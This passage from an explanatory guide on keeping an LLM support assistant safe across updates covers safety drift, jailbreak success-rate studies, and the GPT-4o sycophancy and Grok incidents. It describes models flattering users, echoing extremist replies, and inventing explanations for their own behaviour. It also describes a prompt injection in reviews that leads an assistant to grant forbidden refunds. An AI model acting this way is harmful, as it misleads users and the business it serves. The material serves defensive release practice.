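Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Li and colleagues found the same in their experiments and call the broader problem "safety alignment drift". They define it as a significant departure from the model's original safety policy after further fine-tuning that needs no trigger to appear. A model can drift by refusing too many harmless requests or too few harmful ones. One training run can cause both drift and a backdoor.

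To investigate its new model, the retailer can train another copy of the previous model with the same settings, but on an older batch of chats that it trusts. If the copy's refusals weaken as much as the new model's did, ordinary fine-tuning is the likely cause, and removing chats from the new batch won't help much. If only the new model is worse, the team should examine the new batch.

#### Between model versions

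Chen and colleagues tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, and labelled every response by hand. They then asked the same questions inside a well-known jailbreak.

| Questions answered | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| With the jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

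GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered six more plain questions in 100, an increase small enough that chance could explain some of it. The researchers tried only one jailbreak, which was already circulating online, so OpenAI may have trained the June version of GPT-4 against it.

These models are now old, but newer studies also find that a new version can be more or less safe than the one before it. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave 726 prompts, written by 26 professional red teamers, to four models and later to their successors. Half of the prompts included images. Raters who didn't know which model had produced each response gave 82,256 harm ratings. Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o and more often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on Claude Sonnet 3.5, but less often on Pixtral Large than on Pixtral 12B.

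The changes stated in the paper don't match the success rates it lists, so only the directions of change are usable. Different groups of people also rated the two generations, although the main statistical model allowed for differences between raters. Pixtral Large is a different model from Pixtral 12B, not an update to it, so the comparison is more like a retailer choosing a new base model than receiving an update.

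*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared how three Anthropic models responded to two attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. The first, called tree search here, used a language model to write many versions of a request and develop the most promising ones. The second reworded the request once to make it more persuasive. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five grading models confirmed it.

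| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that received any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, successes among all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, successes among answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, successes among all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, successes among answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Across both attacks, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 appears to have two causes. In the table, much of the difference under tree search disappears when the comparison includes only answered attempts, so it came largely from Fable 5.1 answering more often. The difference under persuasion remains, which suggests that Fable 5.1 is less resistant to persuasion. A single overall rate would have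 hidden both causes, as well as the fall in successful tree-search attacks on child safety from about 10% to 5.5%.

Franco tested Fable 5.1 in a later round than Fable 5 and with a different attacking model, so some of the increase could come from a better attacker. He considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would show whether the attacker contributed to the increase, but he hadn't done that.

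These studies tested models without a company's own prompts, filters and tools, so their rates don't predict how often a support assistant would issue a forbidden refund. The studies still give the retailer good reason to test every model update and keep separate results for each type of attack.

### Three incidents, as the companies described them

#### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This behavioural regression involved no attack on ChatGPT, but OpenAI still considered it a safety concern, partly because people ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

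The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

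OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the release, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said that concerns about behaviour could block future launches even when the metrics looked good.

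By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began returning to the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

The retailer could make the same mistake, because it trains its assistant on chats that customers rated highly, and customers like getting refunds. The assistant could gradually grant more refunds while its satisfaction scores improved.

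#### Grok, May 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes, blames an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

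xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but said that someone had circumvented it. It didn't say who, or how. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change. The company also promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

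Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* also describes a similar, earlier case. In February, an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change for Grok briefly censoring sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. A review rule offers little protection if people can bypass it, so it makes sense for the retailer's release program to check the prompt against the approved version record.

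#### Grok, July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies. An obvious possible cause was xAI's update to the prompt the previous Sunday. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the new text instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased.

xAI named a different cause. According to its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, an update to code upstream of the bot went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and added a set of deprecated instructions to Grok's input. In a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained, the company said that nobody had altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. If so, comparing models would have found nothing.

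The company then ran ablations on the added instructions and identified three that together led Grok to copy the extremist views of the people it was answering. These were to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

It is unclear which check missed the change. The full statement, reposted on *Groks instructies*, describes tests of each new model alone, followed by tests and red teaming of the model connected to the bot, but it doesn't say whether the code update went through any of them. A release check that runs only on new models would miss an update like this.

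xAI switched off the bot on X at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, about 16 hours after the update. It then deleted the instructions, restructured the system and tested the repair on simulations of the posts that had set off the offensive replies. This was a forward repair and not a return to an earlier release.

The explanation is plausible, but outsiders have to take xAI's word for it because they can't rerun the old system. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* argued instead that the real source of the trouble was Musk's effort to build his political views into Grok. It noted that the revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims if evidence supported them. Both accounts could be partly true, because xAI explained how the instructions reached the model on 7 July but not why anyone wrote them.

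During the incident, Grok's replies to users attributed its behaviour to Musk's recent changes to its filters. An investigator shouldn't treat such replies as evidence, because a model can produce a convincing explanation of its behaviour without access to the record of what its developers changed.

### When to roll back and when to repair forward

Suppose the retailer had released the new version before noticing the loyalty attack. It could roll back to an earlier release or repair forward by fixing the current one. Rolling back makes sense when the harm is continuing, nobody knows the cause, and the earlier release doesn't have the fault. The team can then investigate without customers or thieves using the faulty version.

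A forward repair is better than a rollback when the cause is known and easy to remove, or when the old release no longer works, for example because the host has retired the old model or the payment system has changed its interface. It is also the only reasonable choice if the old release has a worse fault.

A rollback can easily reintroduce old vulnerabilities, because it also removes every security fix made since the old release. Suppose that on 20 October the retailer began screening reviews for hidden instructions. Returning to the release of 12 October would stop the loyalty attack but again expose the application to instructions hidden in reviews. The old index might also still contain the hostile review. A related danger appeared in the July incident at xAI, when a code update brought back old, harmful instructions.

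The retailer has several ways to respond:

| Response | Does it keep later fixes? | Has the team tested this combination? |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole release of 12 October | No | Yes, but against an older test suite |
| Restore only the old model | Yes | No |
| Remove the sentence about loyal customers | Yes | No |
| Send every refund to a clerk | Yes | Only if the team prepared for it |

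Restoring one component keeps the later fixes but may create an untested combination, like the one that led to the loyalty attack. For this fault, the best response is probably to immediately send every refund to a clerk, then remove the sentence from the prompt and run the regression suite before allowing automatic refunds again. OpenAI followed a similar order in April 2025, making a quick prompt change to limit the harm before the slower rollback.

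The decision is easier if the team has a fallback release ready. It can apply each security fix to the previous release too and run the current suite on the result. It should also practise switching to that release, since even OpenAI needed a day to complete its rollback. Someone should have the authority to order the switch at night, without waiting for a meeting.

The faulty release may have effects that neither approach can undo. Willison (2025) quotes an xAI statement about a later problem with Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when someone asked for its surname, it searched the internet, sometimes found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, and repeated the name. xAI responded by changing the prompts. The retailer's equivalent would be the chats in which the assistant gave forbidden refunds to supposedly loyal customers. Somebody has to keep those chats out of next month's training data.
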